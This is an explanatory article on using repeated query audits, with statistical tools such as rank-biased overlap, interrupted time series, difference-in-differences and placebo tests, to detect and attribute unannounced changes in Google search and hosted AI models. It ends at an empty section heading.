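# Detecting unannounced changes in search engines and hosted AI models with repeated query audits

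## What is a repeated query audit, and what can it be asked to show?

A repeated query audit is a way to study a computer system from the outside. The auditor sends the system a fixed set of queries at intervals, saves the responses and compares one round with the next. Researchers also call this a longitudinal audit. Most of the experience with it comes from search engines, whose operators keep their ranking code secret. It can also be tried on hosted models, which are AI models that run on a provider's servers and are reached through an app or a programming interface.

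*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) cites a review that counted 62 audits of all kinds of algorithms since 2012, almost half of them about Google. A similar commercial tool is the rank tracker, software that runs a client's chosen searches, usually every day, and records where the client's website appears (Rijo, *Rank tracker*, 2026).

### From a query to a results page

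Google's search engine works in three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs find new pages by following links and reading lists that site owners submit, then download them. In the second, indexing, Google's software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store the result in a very large database called the index, but Google does not guarantee that any page will be included. In the third, serving, the engine finds pages in the index that match a user's query and puts them in order. This order, called the ranking, can depend on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. For example, a search for "bicycle repair shops" gives different lists in Paris and Hong Kong. The ranked list for one query is the results page, often called a SERP (search engine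 results page).

An outsider chooses the query and some of the circumstances of the search, and sees the results page but not the index or the weight of each ranking factor. So when a website disappears from the results, the outsider can't tell from the results page whether the owner edited the site, Google dropped it from the index, a competitor published something better, or Google changed how it ranks pages. Pages come and go all the time, whether or not there is an update, and this ordinary turnover is called churn. *Poisoned Google SERPs*, a 2026 analysis of 27.5 million results pages by Nozzle, a company that sells ranking data, found that when Google had no core update under way, the unpaid results normally kept 88.5% of the sites from the previous check.

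### What Google announces

A core update is a broad change to Google's ranking systems. Google makes several a year and announces each on a public list, but an auditor can learn very little from these notices beyond the dates. Google's *March 2026 core update* (2026) gives a start date of 27 March and an end date of 8 April, but not which queries or kinds of page would be affected. Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates*, a running timeline, records that Google called both this update and the one before it "a regular update designed to better surface relevant, satisfying content". Google used the same wording again in November 2026.

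Google rolls out a core update over days or weeks, so the update's date is a range from start to completion. Of the 17 core updates Google lists from November 2021 to November 2026, the quickest, in December 2024, took six days and the slowest, in March 2024, took 45. The median is about two weeks. *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (Southern, 2026) reports that the latest update started on November 10 and finished on November 24, after nearly 14 days. Results collected during a rollout may come from a partly updated engine, so Google advises site owners to wait at least a full week after completion, then compare that week with a week before the rollout began.

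Google announces only a small part of the changes it makes to search, so a month without an announcement is weak evidence that the ranking stayed the same. It doesn't announce smaller core updates, on the ground that few people would notice them. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 4,781 launches in 2023, or about 13 a day, though these include changes to features and layout as well as to ranking. Google also ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic that year, usually starting with 0.1% of people, so two people searching at the same moment can be using slightly different versions of Google. Sometimes Google stops announcing a whole class of update. In November 2023, according to Search Engine Land, it said that it would keep improving its system for ranking reviews but would no longer announce the changes.

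### What can change behind a model's name

Like a search engine, a hosted model takes in a query and returns an output, and it has at least as many hidden parts in between.

If the request comes through an app, the app may add earlier messages, stored facts about the user, search results or uploaded files. A router may then choose which of several models will handle the request, since one product name can cover more than one model. The provider or the app also places a system prompt, a set of instructions that is often unpublished, before the user's first message. The model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The servers use these to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), pick one, add it to the text and repeat. Numerical precision is the number of bits the servers use to store and multiply the weights. Lower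 precision saves money and time, but the rounding shifts the probabilities slightly. The reasoning effort setting controls how much working the model produces before it answers. Finally, safety filters may check the request or the answer and block or replace it.

A provider can change a hosted model's weights, system prompt or numerical precision without changing the model's name. Each change would affect the answers differently. New weights can affect every answer, while a new line about tone in the system prompt might change how every answer opens without affecting the arithmetic. Lower precision might change answers only where two next tokens were nearly equally likely. Answers also vary when nothing has changed, because most services pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers a minute apart.

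Providers offer some protection against a name coming to refer to a different model. A snapshot is a version of a model that is meant to stay fixed, traditionally with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in an edition from the time of its Claude 4.1 models, aliases move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 9 July 2026 lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias that sends requests to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol`. It can be hard to find out when an alias moved. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to the snapshot of 6 August 2024, and received a table showing where each alias pointed.

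The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic used to put dates in its snapshot names and promised that models with the same date were identical on every platform and did not change. Names since the Claude 4.6 generation have no date, but Anthropic still promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that "the underlying model remains constant" for as long as the name exists. A short name with a version number is therefore a fixed version in Anthropic's current scheme, while OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias. Read literally, Anthropic's promise covers the model and doesn't obviously extend to an app built around it. Some users also have no fixed version to request. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, researchers asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model. They were content for the system prompt to stay secret, provided that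 the behaviour did not change after they had published results based on it.

The closest equivalent to Google's list of updates is an AI provider's release log. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, list GPT-5.6 Sol as arriving in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026. Such logs don't help detect silent changes, which providers make without telling users at the time.

### Collecting the data

Ulloa and colleagues learned the practical rules by running 15 rounds of data collection between February 2020 and May 2021. They used up to 720 "virtual agents" (automated browsers that type, click and scroll roughly as a person would) at a time. In one round, the agents searched for "Donald Trump", "Joe Biden" and "US elections" 330 times over more than four days.

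The queries have to stay the same from round to round, but search engines can change them by correcting the spelling. One turned the Spanish "protesta" into "protestant". Location has to stay the same too. Rijo gives the example of a Manchester plumber who might rank 14th for "emergency plumber" in a check with no set location and third on a phone with a Manchester postcode. Both figures would be correct. Trackers therefore specify the country, language and device for each query, and often the city.

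Results can also differ because of personalisation, the adjustment of results to a user's location or history. To remove the effect of history, Ulloa and colleagues wiped each browser's cookies, cache and stored data before the first query and after every later one. Some differences remain even between identical clean browsers, and the researchers call this randomisation. An auditor can't remove it but can measure it by having several machines with different internet addresses send the same query at the same time. To keep their queries simultaneous, the agents in the later rounds began a new search every seven minutes, on the minute. A difference between this week's results and last week's is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the difference between identical machines searching at the same time.

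The last rule is to archive everything. Search engines change their page layout without warning, and a program that extracts only the links can break without anyone noticing. Ulloa and colleagues saved the full code of every page so that they could extract the results again later. The archive should also include a record of failures, because failures are rarely random. In October 2020, only 30% of their Chrome agents got a results page from Google's main search, compared with 99% of their Firefox agents. The researchers had noticed that Google detected their software more often in Chrome.

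Detection has since become a much bigger problem. Google offers outsiders no programming interface for rankings, and Rijo reports that its spam policies specifically mention scraping results for rank-checking without permission. *Why Google ranking data collection is changing* (Beus), an account by the ranking-data company SISTRIX, says that Google has returned at most ten results per request since September 2025. Worse, since September 2026 Google has answered some automated requests with complete, normal-looking pages full of the wrong websites. Nozzle put the share at 8.0% of pages from 13 September on, up from 0.17% before. Its competitor DemandSphere put it at roughly 11%, according to *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026), and SISTRIX has seen such pages too.

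All three companies sell this data and have an interest in how the story is told. Nozzle counts a page as "poisoned" when fewer than half of the query's usual sites appear and those sites later return, so a brief but genuine reshuffle would qualify. Still, the same definition gave a rate nearly fifty times lower before mid-September, and three competitors describe the same thing. The problem probably also affected measurements of the next core update. Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, found the tracking tools calmer than usual for such an update and suspected that Google was partly blocking them, so the low readings could reflect either a mild update or faulty measurement.

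These rules must be adapted somewhat for hosted models. The auditor starts a fresh conversation for each query, with any memory feature off, and uses a single endpoint, the address where one provider serves one named model. The auditor also sets an explicit value for every setting the interface exposes, such as reasoning effort, because defaults can change. In each round, the auditor sends each query many times and archives every full response with the time and the exact model name.

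### Three separate questions

An auditor with two rounds of outputs can ask whether something changed, whether quality changed, and what caused the change. Answering each question requires different evidence.

Detecting a change means showing that the outputs differ between rounds by more than churn would produce, and so come from a different distribution than before. Assessing quality also requires a standard, such as human relevance judgments or an answer key. Quality can improve on some tasks while getting worse on others. The forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* includes a developer's quotation of a 2023 passage in which OpenAI acknowledged that most of its measurements had improved but some tasks might have got worse. OpenAI therefore let users stay on an older version.

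Attribution, which means showing that a particular update caused the shift, is the hardest of the three to do from outside. Google can show its raters two sets of results for the same query, with and without a proposed change, and did so in 124,942 experiments in 2023. An outside auditor can only compare results from before and after the update, and other changes in between may also have affected them. Statistical designs can narrow down the causes but can't recreate Google's side-by-side comparison.

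One of Nozzle's examples shows how easily the questions can be confused. On 4 October 2026 its tracker searched for "white label local seo" and got a page of companies that sell search marketing services for others to rebrand. On 7 October the same search returned none of the nine earlier sites. The results now included a WordPress development tool, a steakhouse in Jackson Hole, a directory of county health departments and USA.gov, and would have been worse for almost anyone typing that query. A Google spam update was rolling out over those days, so an auditor might well have blamed it. Nozzle instead attributes the change to Google's treatment of automated visitors. The timing supports that explanation, since pages of this kind first appeared on 20 September, four days before the spam update began. If Nozzle is right, ordinary searchers never saw the bad page, and the quality of Google's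 search had not changed for them.

For a hosted model, suppose an auditor sends the same 200 school maths problems to `gpt-5.6` every Monday, and one Monday the answers are half as long. If their length had barely varied before, something has changed. If the model still gets 180 right, as it did the week before, its accuracy has held, though a pupil who needed to see the working might find the new answers worse. The cause could be that the `gpt-5.6` alias now points to a different model, that the default reasoning effort is lower, or that the system prompt is new. The auditor can narrow this down if they have also been sending the same problems to `gpt-5.6-sol` all along. If those answers have kept their old length, the alias is the most likely cause. If they have also become shorter, the cause is more likely something that both names share.

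## How can a before-and-after comparison single out one update?

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 queries to a search engine in the week before a core update starts rolling out, and sends them again four weeks later, when the rollout is over. Low-quality sites supply 20% of the results in the first round and 15% in the second. The results have improved by that measure, but the auditor can't yet attribute the whole five-point drop to the update, because other things besides the ranking could have changed in those four weeks.

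### Ranking, web and noise

The measured quality of a results page depends on five things:

$$Y = f(R, W, q, u) + \varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the ranking system, $W$ is the web on that day, $q$ is the query, and $u$ is the searcher's context, such as location and device. The noise term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation between identical searches at the same moment. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI-written answers, uses nearly the same variables. It gives each stage of a generative engine its own noise term, since chance can affect whether the engine searches at all, what it finds, and how it words the answer.

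The auditor can keep $q$ and $u$ constant by sending the same queries from the same simulated location, and can reduce $\varepsilon$ by repeating each query and averaging the results. But nobody outside the company can keep $R$ or $W$ constant, so the raw difference compares the new ranking on the new web with the old ranking on the old web. The table adds the two combinations the auditor never sees, which are the new ranking on the old web and the old ranking on the new web.

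| Share of low-quality results | Web in the first round | Web in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 20% (observed) | 18% |
| New ranking | 16% | 15% (observed) |

Suppose some junk sites shut down between the rounds for reasons unrelated to the ranking update. Under the old ranking, that alone would have lowered the share from 20% to 18%. If the web had not changed, the new ranking would have lowered it from 20% to 16%. But some of the pages it would have demoted were already gone by the second round, so on that round's web it lowers the share only from 18% to 15%. The total fall of five points is the four points from the new ranking plus the two from the site closures, minus one point because the two effects overlap.

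Statisticians call that overlap an interaction. Because of it, "the effect of the update" has two correct values, four points on the old web and three on the new. The effect would instead have been larger on the new web if spammers had published many machine-written pages between the rounds and the new ranking had been better at demoting them.

Unlike Google's raters, an outside auditor can't see the old and new rankings applied to the same web, so they have to estimate the 18% share that the old ranking would have produced in the second round. They can estimate it from the engine's own past results, using an interrupted time series, or from another engine's results, using a comparison series.

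After an update's rollout ends, $R$ can keep changing, and $W$ can change in response. Google's John Mueller said the company does much of the work for a core update beforehand, with data collected up to then, but that "afterwards the data updates over time normally", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Core Updates Uses Data Before Launch* (2022). The ranking a month after an update may therefore differ a little from the ranking on the day the rollout ended. Site owners who lose visitors also rewrite or delete pages, so some of the later change in $W$ results from the change in $R$. The longer the auditor waits, the more the comparison includes people's responses to the update as well as the effect of the ranking code. That combined effect may be of more interest to the public.

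### Measuring change and measuring quality

The auditor also has to choose what $Y$ measures, such as how much a results page has changed or how good it is.

The simplest measure of change is the Jaccard index, which is the number of results that two lists share divided by the number of different results in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same members. If two pages of ten results share nine, there are eleven different results in all and the index is 9/11, or 0.82. Order doesn't affect the index, so reversing the results on a page still gives a score of 1.

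Order matters a great deal to searchers, who mostly look at the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap for this reason. They wanted a measure that gives the top ranks more weight and also copes with lists that are cut short or have only some members in common, and they found that none existed. To compute it, take the first $d$ results of each list, count how many they share, and divide by $d$. This fraction is the agreement at depth $d$, written $A_d$. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

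$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The setting $p$, between 0 and 1, represents a searcher's persistence, modelled as the probability of going on to the next result after each one. At $p = 0.9$ the searcher looks at ten results on average, and at $p = 0.5$ two. The rank-biased overlap score is 0 for lists with no overlap and 1 for identical lists (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*).

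Suppose one new site replaces a result on a page of ten and the other nine stay where they were. If the new site is in tenth place, rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.9$ is 0.96. If it is in first place, the score is 0.73. The Jaccard index is 0.82 in both cases. Both overlap scores depend on the assumption that the lists still agree at a 90% rate below tenth place, where the auditor hasn't seen the results. This assumption matters for Google, which returns at most ten results per request, because at $p = 0.9$ about 35% of the weight falls on depths beyond the tenth. An auditor should report $p$ with the score, since changing $p$ changes the score for the same two pages.

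Neither measure shows whether a new result is any good. The score is 0.73 whether a public health agency replaces a scam site at the top of the page or the scam site replaces the agency. To measure quality, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as domain reliability scores or relevance scores. Domain reliability scores rate whole websites. The auditor can average them over a results page, or choose a cut-off and calculate the share of low-quality results. Relevance scores come from people who judge how well each page answers the query. Reliability scores are cheap and stay fixed from round to round, but they miss useless pages on reliable sites, and many sites have no score. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected results for 1.4 million queries and found that only about 890,000 of the results pages in their first round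 had even one rated site that wasn't social media. Relevance scores are based on the page itself, but they cost far more, and the judges must not know which round a page came from.

Search results can change a lot while their average quality stays steady. In Robertson and colleagues' data, only about a third of the web addresses returned for a query were still there some five months later, while average domain quality moved from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole study. An auditor who had computed only overlap scores might have reported a drastic change.

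Rank-biased overlap can measure how much an engine's results have changed if the auditor compares its current list with an earlier one. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) instead uses it to compare the engine's list with an ideal ranking, which makes it a quality score.

### Extending the earlier trend

With only two rounds, the auditor has to assume that the share of low-quality results would have stayed at 20% without the update. With an interrupted time series, the auditor can make the weaker assumption that the existing trend would have continued. If the share had been falling by half a point a week for three months, it would have reached 18% four weeks later even without the update, so the auditor would attribute three points of the drop to the update instead of five.

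The usual way to do the calculation is a regression with a bend in it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t + e_t$$

$T$ is the number of weeks since the first round, and $T_0$ is the week of the update. $X_t$ is 0 before the update and 1 after it. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the starting level, and $\beta_1$ is the weekly trend before the update. The level term, $\beta_2$, is the jump at the update. The slope term, $\beta_3$, is the change in the weekly trend after the update, and $e_t$ is the difference between the measured value and the line.

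The formula comes from a widely used tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. The first printed version multiplied $\beta_3$ by $T$ instead of $T - T_0$, an easy mistake to repeat, and a 2020 *Corrigendum* corrected it. Suppose an update in week 30 causes an immediate drop of three points, followed by a further fall of 0.1 points a week. The correct formula gives $\beta_2 = -3$. The original gives $\beta_2 = 0$ because its $\beta_2$ measures the gap between the two lines at week 0, so an auditor who read it as the jump would conclude that the update caused no immediate drop.

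The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, with 600 to 1,100 cases a month, and the model showed a drop of about 11% after the ban. This was a good case partly because the ban started everywhere on one day. The researchers also had medical evidence that the acute effects of smoke fade quickly, so they could decide beforehand to look for a jump and not a change of slope. Deciding beforehand matters because an analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to mistake random variation for an effect.

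Google's core updates take more than a day to roll out, and they don't always move results in one direction. The March 2024 update officially started on 5 March. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Urges Patience As The March 2024 Core Update Continues To Rollout* (2024) recorded ranking shifts on 8 and 9 March, some reversals on the 12th and more movement on the 15th. A model with a single jump on 5 March fits this pattern badly. The auditor can instead leave out the rounds inside the rollout window, or model the rollout as a gradual slope. Leaving them out is cleaner, but that rollout lasted 45 days, so the auditor would have to extend the old trend over more than six weeks to estimate what results would have looked like without the update.

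Short histories are a bigger problem. Google finished one core update on 8 April 2026 and began the next on 21 May, according to *Google Algorithm Updates*, a list kept by the search-data vendor Pi Datametrics. An auditor could run only about six weekly rounds between them. Suppose the share of low-quality results in each round has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the auditor fits a line to six rounds and extends it four weeks, the prediction has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an apparent effect of three points could easily be prediction error. With 24 rounds, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. But 24 weeks of history usually include an earlier update, which may have changed the trend, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that extra history does harm when the earlier trend differs from the recent one.

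These standard errors also make the margin of error too small, because they treat each week's error as independent of the last. A junk site that gets into the results this week will probably still be there next week. This resemblance between neighbouring observations is called autocorrelation.

Updates can also overlap or come within days of each other. Seobility, which makes search-optimisation software, lists a Google spam update on 24 and 25 March 2026 and a core update starting on 27 March. A "before" round collected over the week leading up to the core update would therefore overlap with the spam update. An auditor who wanted to isolate the core update would have to collect that round between 25 and 27 March, which leaves almost no time. Search Engine Journal reported that when a ranking bug coincided with the August 2024 core update, Mueller told site owners it wasn't worth trying to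 separate the two effects.

Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, had to separate the effects of two overlapping YouTube changes. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending some misleading videos but leave them on the site. The researchers counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit for about four months before and after the announcement. Because YouTube had suggested a phased change, they expected a change in the slope of the trend rather than an immediate jump. Links to conspiracy videos did fall by roughly 0.7% a day, with no significant jump. But on 1 February YouTube also removed a feature that automatically tweeted new uploads, and the share of tweets with a YouTube link dropped sharply. A raw comparison would have mixed that drop with the effect of the recommendation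 change. The researchers controlled for the total number of YouTube videos shared each day, which they could do only because they knew about the second change.

A before-and-after comparison requires a date for the update. If there is none, auditors have to estimate one using change-point detection, a family of methods for finding when the behaviour of a series shifted.

### Comparing with an engine that did not update

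Another search engine crawls much the same web. If junk sites shut down all over the world, its results should improve too, whatever Google does with its ranking. In the invented audit, the auditor sent the same 1,000 queries to a second engine, where the share of low-quality results fell from 24% to 22%. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts that change from the first:

$$(15 - 20) - (22 - 24) = -5 - (-2) = -3$$

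The estimated effect of the update is a fall of three percentage points, from 18% to 15% in the table. This estimate applies to the web as it was in the second round, because the calculation uses the second engine to estimate the 18%, which was not measured.

The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the two engines' shares would have changed by the same amount. The shares don't have to start at the same level, and here they don't. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) adds two more assumptions, that the update has no effect before it starts and that it doesn't affect the comparison series.

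"The same amount" can mean the same number of points or the same proportion. The second engine's share fell by two points, from 24% to 22%, which is a fall of one twelfth. If web changes lower both engines' shares by the same number of points, the first engine's share would have gone from 20% to 18% without the update, and the update's effect is 3 points. If web changes act in proportion, the first engine's share would have fallen to about 18.3%, and the effect is 3.3 points. Both assumptions can't be right unless the engines start with equal shares, and data from two rounds can't show which one is.

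With more rounds, the auditor can check whether the engines moved in parallel before the update. The check is worth doing, but passing it doesn't prove that they would have stayed parallel without the update. Roth and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which the heights of boys and girls rise together until about 13 and then diverge, though bar mitzvahs, which happen at that age, don't cause the divergence. The check also often misses trends that were already diverging. Suppose the engines are slowly drifting apart and the update does nothing. If the drift is large enough for the check to catch it half the time, then under simple conditions the drift will also produce a false "effect" half the time, ten times as often as a standard 5% test should. In simulations in *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026), the check caught diverging trends in only about a quarter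 of noisy series with 24 time points, and in about two thirds with 312 points.

A drift just before the update is also hard to interpret. As *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out, it may mean that the trends were never parallel, that the update had begun to take effect early, or both. Early effects are possible in search because Google runs experiments on live traffic. Most of these experiments start too small to affect an audit much, but a larger one could.

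For search, the most fragile assumption seems to be that the other engine is untouched. Some smaller engines buy results from larger ones, and an engine that showed Google's results would get Google's update as well, so the estimate would shrink towards zero. The update can also affect the second engine by changing the web itself. If half of that engine's two-point improvement came from site owners deleting junk pages after Google demoted them, it would have improved by only one point without the update. The update's full effect on the first engine, including the deletions, would then be four points, not three. The comparison engine may also have launched its own update in the same month.

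Choosing a comparison series inside the same service doesn't remove the problem. Buntain and colleagues used mainstream news videos as their control, and links to those videos rose. They also observe that when YouTube stops recommending a video, a slot opens for another. If news videos filled some of those slots, the control group gained from a change that was supposed to leave it unaffected. On Google, the auditor might compare queries that an update affects with queries that it doesn't, but a core update is broad by definition, so it would be hard to name queries that it doesn't affect.

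Still, a flawed comparison is often much better than none. Manca and colleagues simulated a policy with a true effect of 2 units and added an unrelated event that affected both the treated series and the control at the same moment. An interrupted time series without a control was off by about 1 unit, half the effect. When the two series otherwise ran in parallel, the methods that properly used the control were off by at most 0.07 units.

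The approach they favour combines the two designs. The auditor subtracts one engine's score from the other's in every round, then fits an interrupted time series to the gap. In the invented audit, the gap goes from $20 - 24 = -4$ to $15 - 22 = -7$, the same fall of three points. But a trend term can now absorb a steady drift between the engines, so their scores no longer have to run exactly parallel. Autocorrelation is still a problem. When the simulated errors were strongly correlated from one period to the next, 95% intervals from models with a time trend contained the true effect only 81% to 87% of the time.

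### Repeating the comparison on ordinary dates

The estimate of minus three points still needs a margin of error. The 1,000 queries in each round all went to the same two engines, so they can't be treated as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If a technical problem affected the second engine for a week, it would affect all of that engine's queries together, and adding more queries wouldn't average it away. Roth and colleagues discuss this problem for studies with a handful of US states, where standard formulas can work poorly even if each state contributes thousands of people. A search audit has about as extreme a version of the problem as possible when it compares one updated engine with one other engine.

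To see how much the estimate varies on its own, the auditor can repeat the calculation around placebo dates, which are dates with no known update. The queries, the two engines and the four weeks between rounds stay the same. If ten placebo dates give differences between −1.8 and +1.6, the update's −3 is lower than all of them.

That sounds decisive, but it supports a one-sided p-value of only about 0.09. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the update did nothing, and "one-sided" means that the auditor decided in advance to count only falls. If the update did nothing, its date is simply one more ordinary date. There are then eleven differences, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The update's would come out lowest by luck one time in eleven. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula, where $m$ is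 the number of placebo results and $b$ is how many of them are at least as extreme as the real one:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} = \frac{0+1}{10+1} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

The common mistake is to use $b/m$. Here that would give 0/10, implying that chance could never produce such a fall, which ten tries can't show.

This formula uses only the ranking of the results, so an estimate of −30 would also get 1 in 11. The 0.09 reflects the small number of placebo dates as much as the update itself. To reach 0.05, the update's estimate would have to outrank the estimates from 19 placebo dates, and to reach 0.01 it would have to outrank 99. Google has launched a core update about every four months, which leaves roughly 14 quiet weeks between updates, enough for three separate four-week comparisons. At that rate, 19 comparisons would take about two years. The auditor could fit in more by overlapping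 the periods, but they would share much of the same data and wouldn't be independent.

The logic also requires that the update be the only relevant difference between its date and the placebo dates. It would fail if, for example, Google tended to launch updates when spam was surging, or if all the placebo dates fell in summer and the update came just before Christmas. Each comparison also has to span the same number of days, because the web changes more in 45 days than in seven. Since Google leaves many changes unannounced, some placebo dates will contain small updates. That makes the placebo differences larger and the test harder to pass, but it's a reasonable standard if the auditor wants to know whether a core update did more than Google's routine changes.

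In a study that Martinez reviews, a control group and a placebo test both weakened the evidence for a large apparent effect. The owners of a website changed some of its pages so that AI systems would be more likely to use them, and visits to those pages from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold. But visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54. The interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, but a cautious placebo test on other dates gave a p-value of 0.16. Martinez calls the effect suggestive and not causally established.

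The auditor can also use the placebo differences to show how far the parallel-trends assumption would have to fail to explain the result without the update. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting this as a multiple of the largest departure seen before the event. If the placebo dates all come from before the update, the largest departure in the invented audit is 1.8 points. Ignoring sampling error, the two engines would have had to drift apart by three points for unrelated reasons, about 1.7 times the largest departure in the ten ordinary periods. Whether that is plausible depends on what else happened in those four weeks. If a spam update ran in the same period, as one did in March 2026, it could easily have moved the results that far, and small placebo differences would be no evidence against that.

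## What did audits of search results around Google's updates find?

Few researchers have measured the quality of search results before and after a known Google update. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) points out that most of Google's major updates came after the last major study of search quality, which used data from 2011. Still, three academic audits have collected results across updates, and all three detected changes. Attributing those changes to the updates was harder, mostly because of when the audits collected their data.

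### Affiliate spam in product reviews

Many review websites use affiliate links, which earn them a commission when a reader follows the link to a shop and buys something. A site can profit from ranking well for "best headphones" without testing any. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) examined whether search engines were becoming less able to keep such sites from ranking well. They used two public catalogues of product categories to build 7,392 queries starting with "best", including "best anvils" and "best alphabet toys".

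The researchers collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this on 24 August 2022, on 26 October, and then about every two weeks until 19 September 2023. They also downloaded the pages behind the results and counted the links that matched any of nine large affiliate networks. To follow the counts over time, they used the 95th percentile, the number of affiliate links that only 5% of the pages exceed, which describes the pages with the most affiliate links rather than the typical page.

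As a baseline, the researchers sent the same queries to ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple word-matching formula to a fixed collection of popular web pages. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage and 42% of those from Bing, compared with 18% of those from ChatNoir and 2.35% of the whole collection. So the commercial engines return far more affiliate content than its share of the web would suggest. But the baseline can't show how Google's results would have changed without an update, because ChatNoir's ranking and pages stay fixed. If spam sites shut down across the web, ChatNoir would still return its stored copies. Estimating an update's effect requires a comparison with another live engine. Bing is the only one in this audit that adds a separate comparison, since DuckDuckGo's results were nearly the same as Bing's.

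On Startpage, the 95th percentile dropped sharply after September 2022. It dropped again around Google's product reviews update of February 2023, and slightly further around the reviews update in April. Between updates it rose slowly. Outright spam sites were usually short-lived. Larger "review farms", which publish low-effort product lists in bulk, often disappeared around an update and later returned.

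Before looking at the trend, the researchers had set out three possible patterns: the engines could be losing to spam, they could be winning, or spam could keep entering and leaving the results as each side adjusted to the other. They judged the third most likely. Google showed somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and despite the paper's title, the researchers did not find that it was steadily getting worse.

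They credit the largest effect to two updates together, the helpful content update of August 2022 and the product reviews update of September 2022. But they had only one collection from before either update, and Google's own list shows how much happened before the next one:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Length of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First collection | |
| 25 August | Helpful content update starts | 15 days |
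| 12 September | Core update starts | 14 days |
| 20 September | Product reviews update starts | 6 days |
| 19 October | Spam update starts | 2 days |
| 26 October | Second collection | |

Four of the eleven updates in the study period fall in this nine-week gap, and the data don't show how much each contributed to the drop. There is also only one earlier collection, which is too few to project a trend or measure churn. If the count was unusually high on 24 August, part of the drop was a return to normal.

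Bing's results somewhat strengthen the case that Google's updates caused the drop. Startpage's count fell that autumn, while the counts for Bing and DuckDuckGo kept climbing until about January. If spam sites had been disappearing everywhere, all three counts should have fallen, so the cause was probably specific to Google, and the updates are the obvious candidate. This is decent evidence that Google's changes that autumn, taken together, reduced affiliate spam in product searches, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of any single change.

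The dips in February and April 2023 have fortnightly collections on both sides, which is a much better design. But Google updated its ranking so often that, by its own dates, an announced rollout was under way on 99 of the 328 days from the second collection to the last. A spam site that vanished from the results on a random day would have had about a three in ten chance of doing so during a rollout. With collections two weeks apart, even more disappearances would seem to coincide with one. Bevendorff and colleagues read the dips off the plotted series and did not compare them with movements in periods without an announced rollout, so it is hard to know how unusual they were.

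Some of the sites may also have disappeared for reasons unrelated to Google's updates. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a seemingly legitimate review site suddenly switches to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon's search results. Some of these sites had probably been sold or hijacked. Most of the spam sites they identified were defunct by the last data collection. They think an update is the likely trigger for such disappearances but say the exact cause is unclear.

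Affiliate links are also only a rough proxy for quality, since honest, careful reviewers may use them too. The researchers also measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. A low ratio indicates repetitive text, although longer texts also tend to score lower. The ratio fell on all the commercial engines over the year. Google's results may therefore have come to contain fewer affiliate links but more repetitive text, and whether they improved depends on which measure one values more.

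A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of search. This is a fair reason not to generalise from the study, since the researchers chose product reviews because they considered them especially vulnerable to spam. But it is not relevant to whether Google's updates changed the results for product reviews.

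Until the last two collections, pages near the top of Startpage's results had clearly more affiliate links than pages further down, with the average falling by about 0.20 links per position. In those two collections, from late August 2023, it fell by only 0.07 per position, which suggests that Google had begun to rank some affiliate pages lower. A core update had started on 22 August. But the study ended in September, a few days into another update, and Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether the change would last.

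### Bing's unexplained fall

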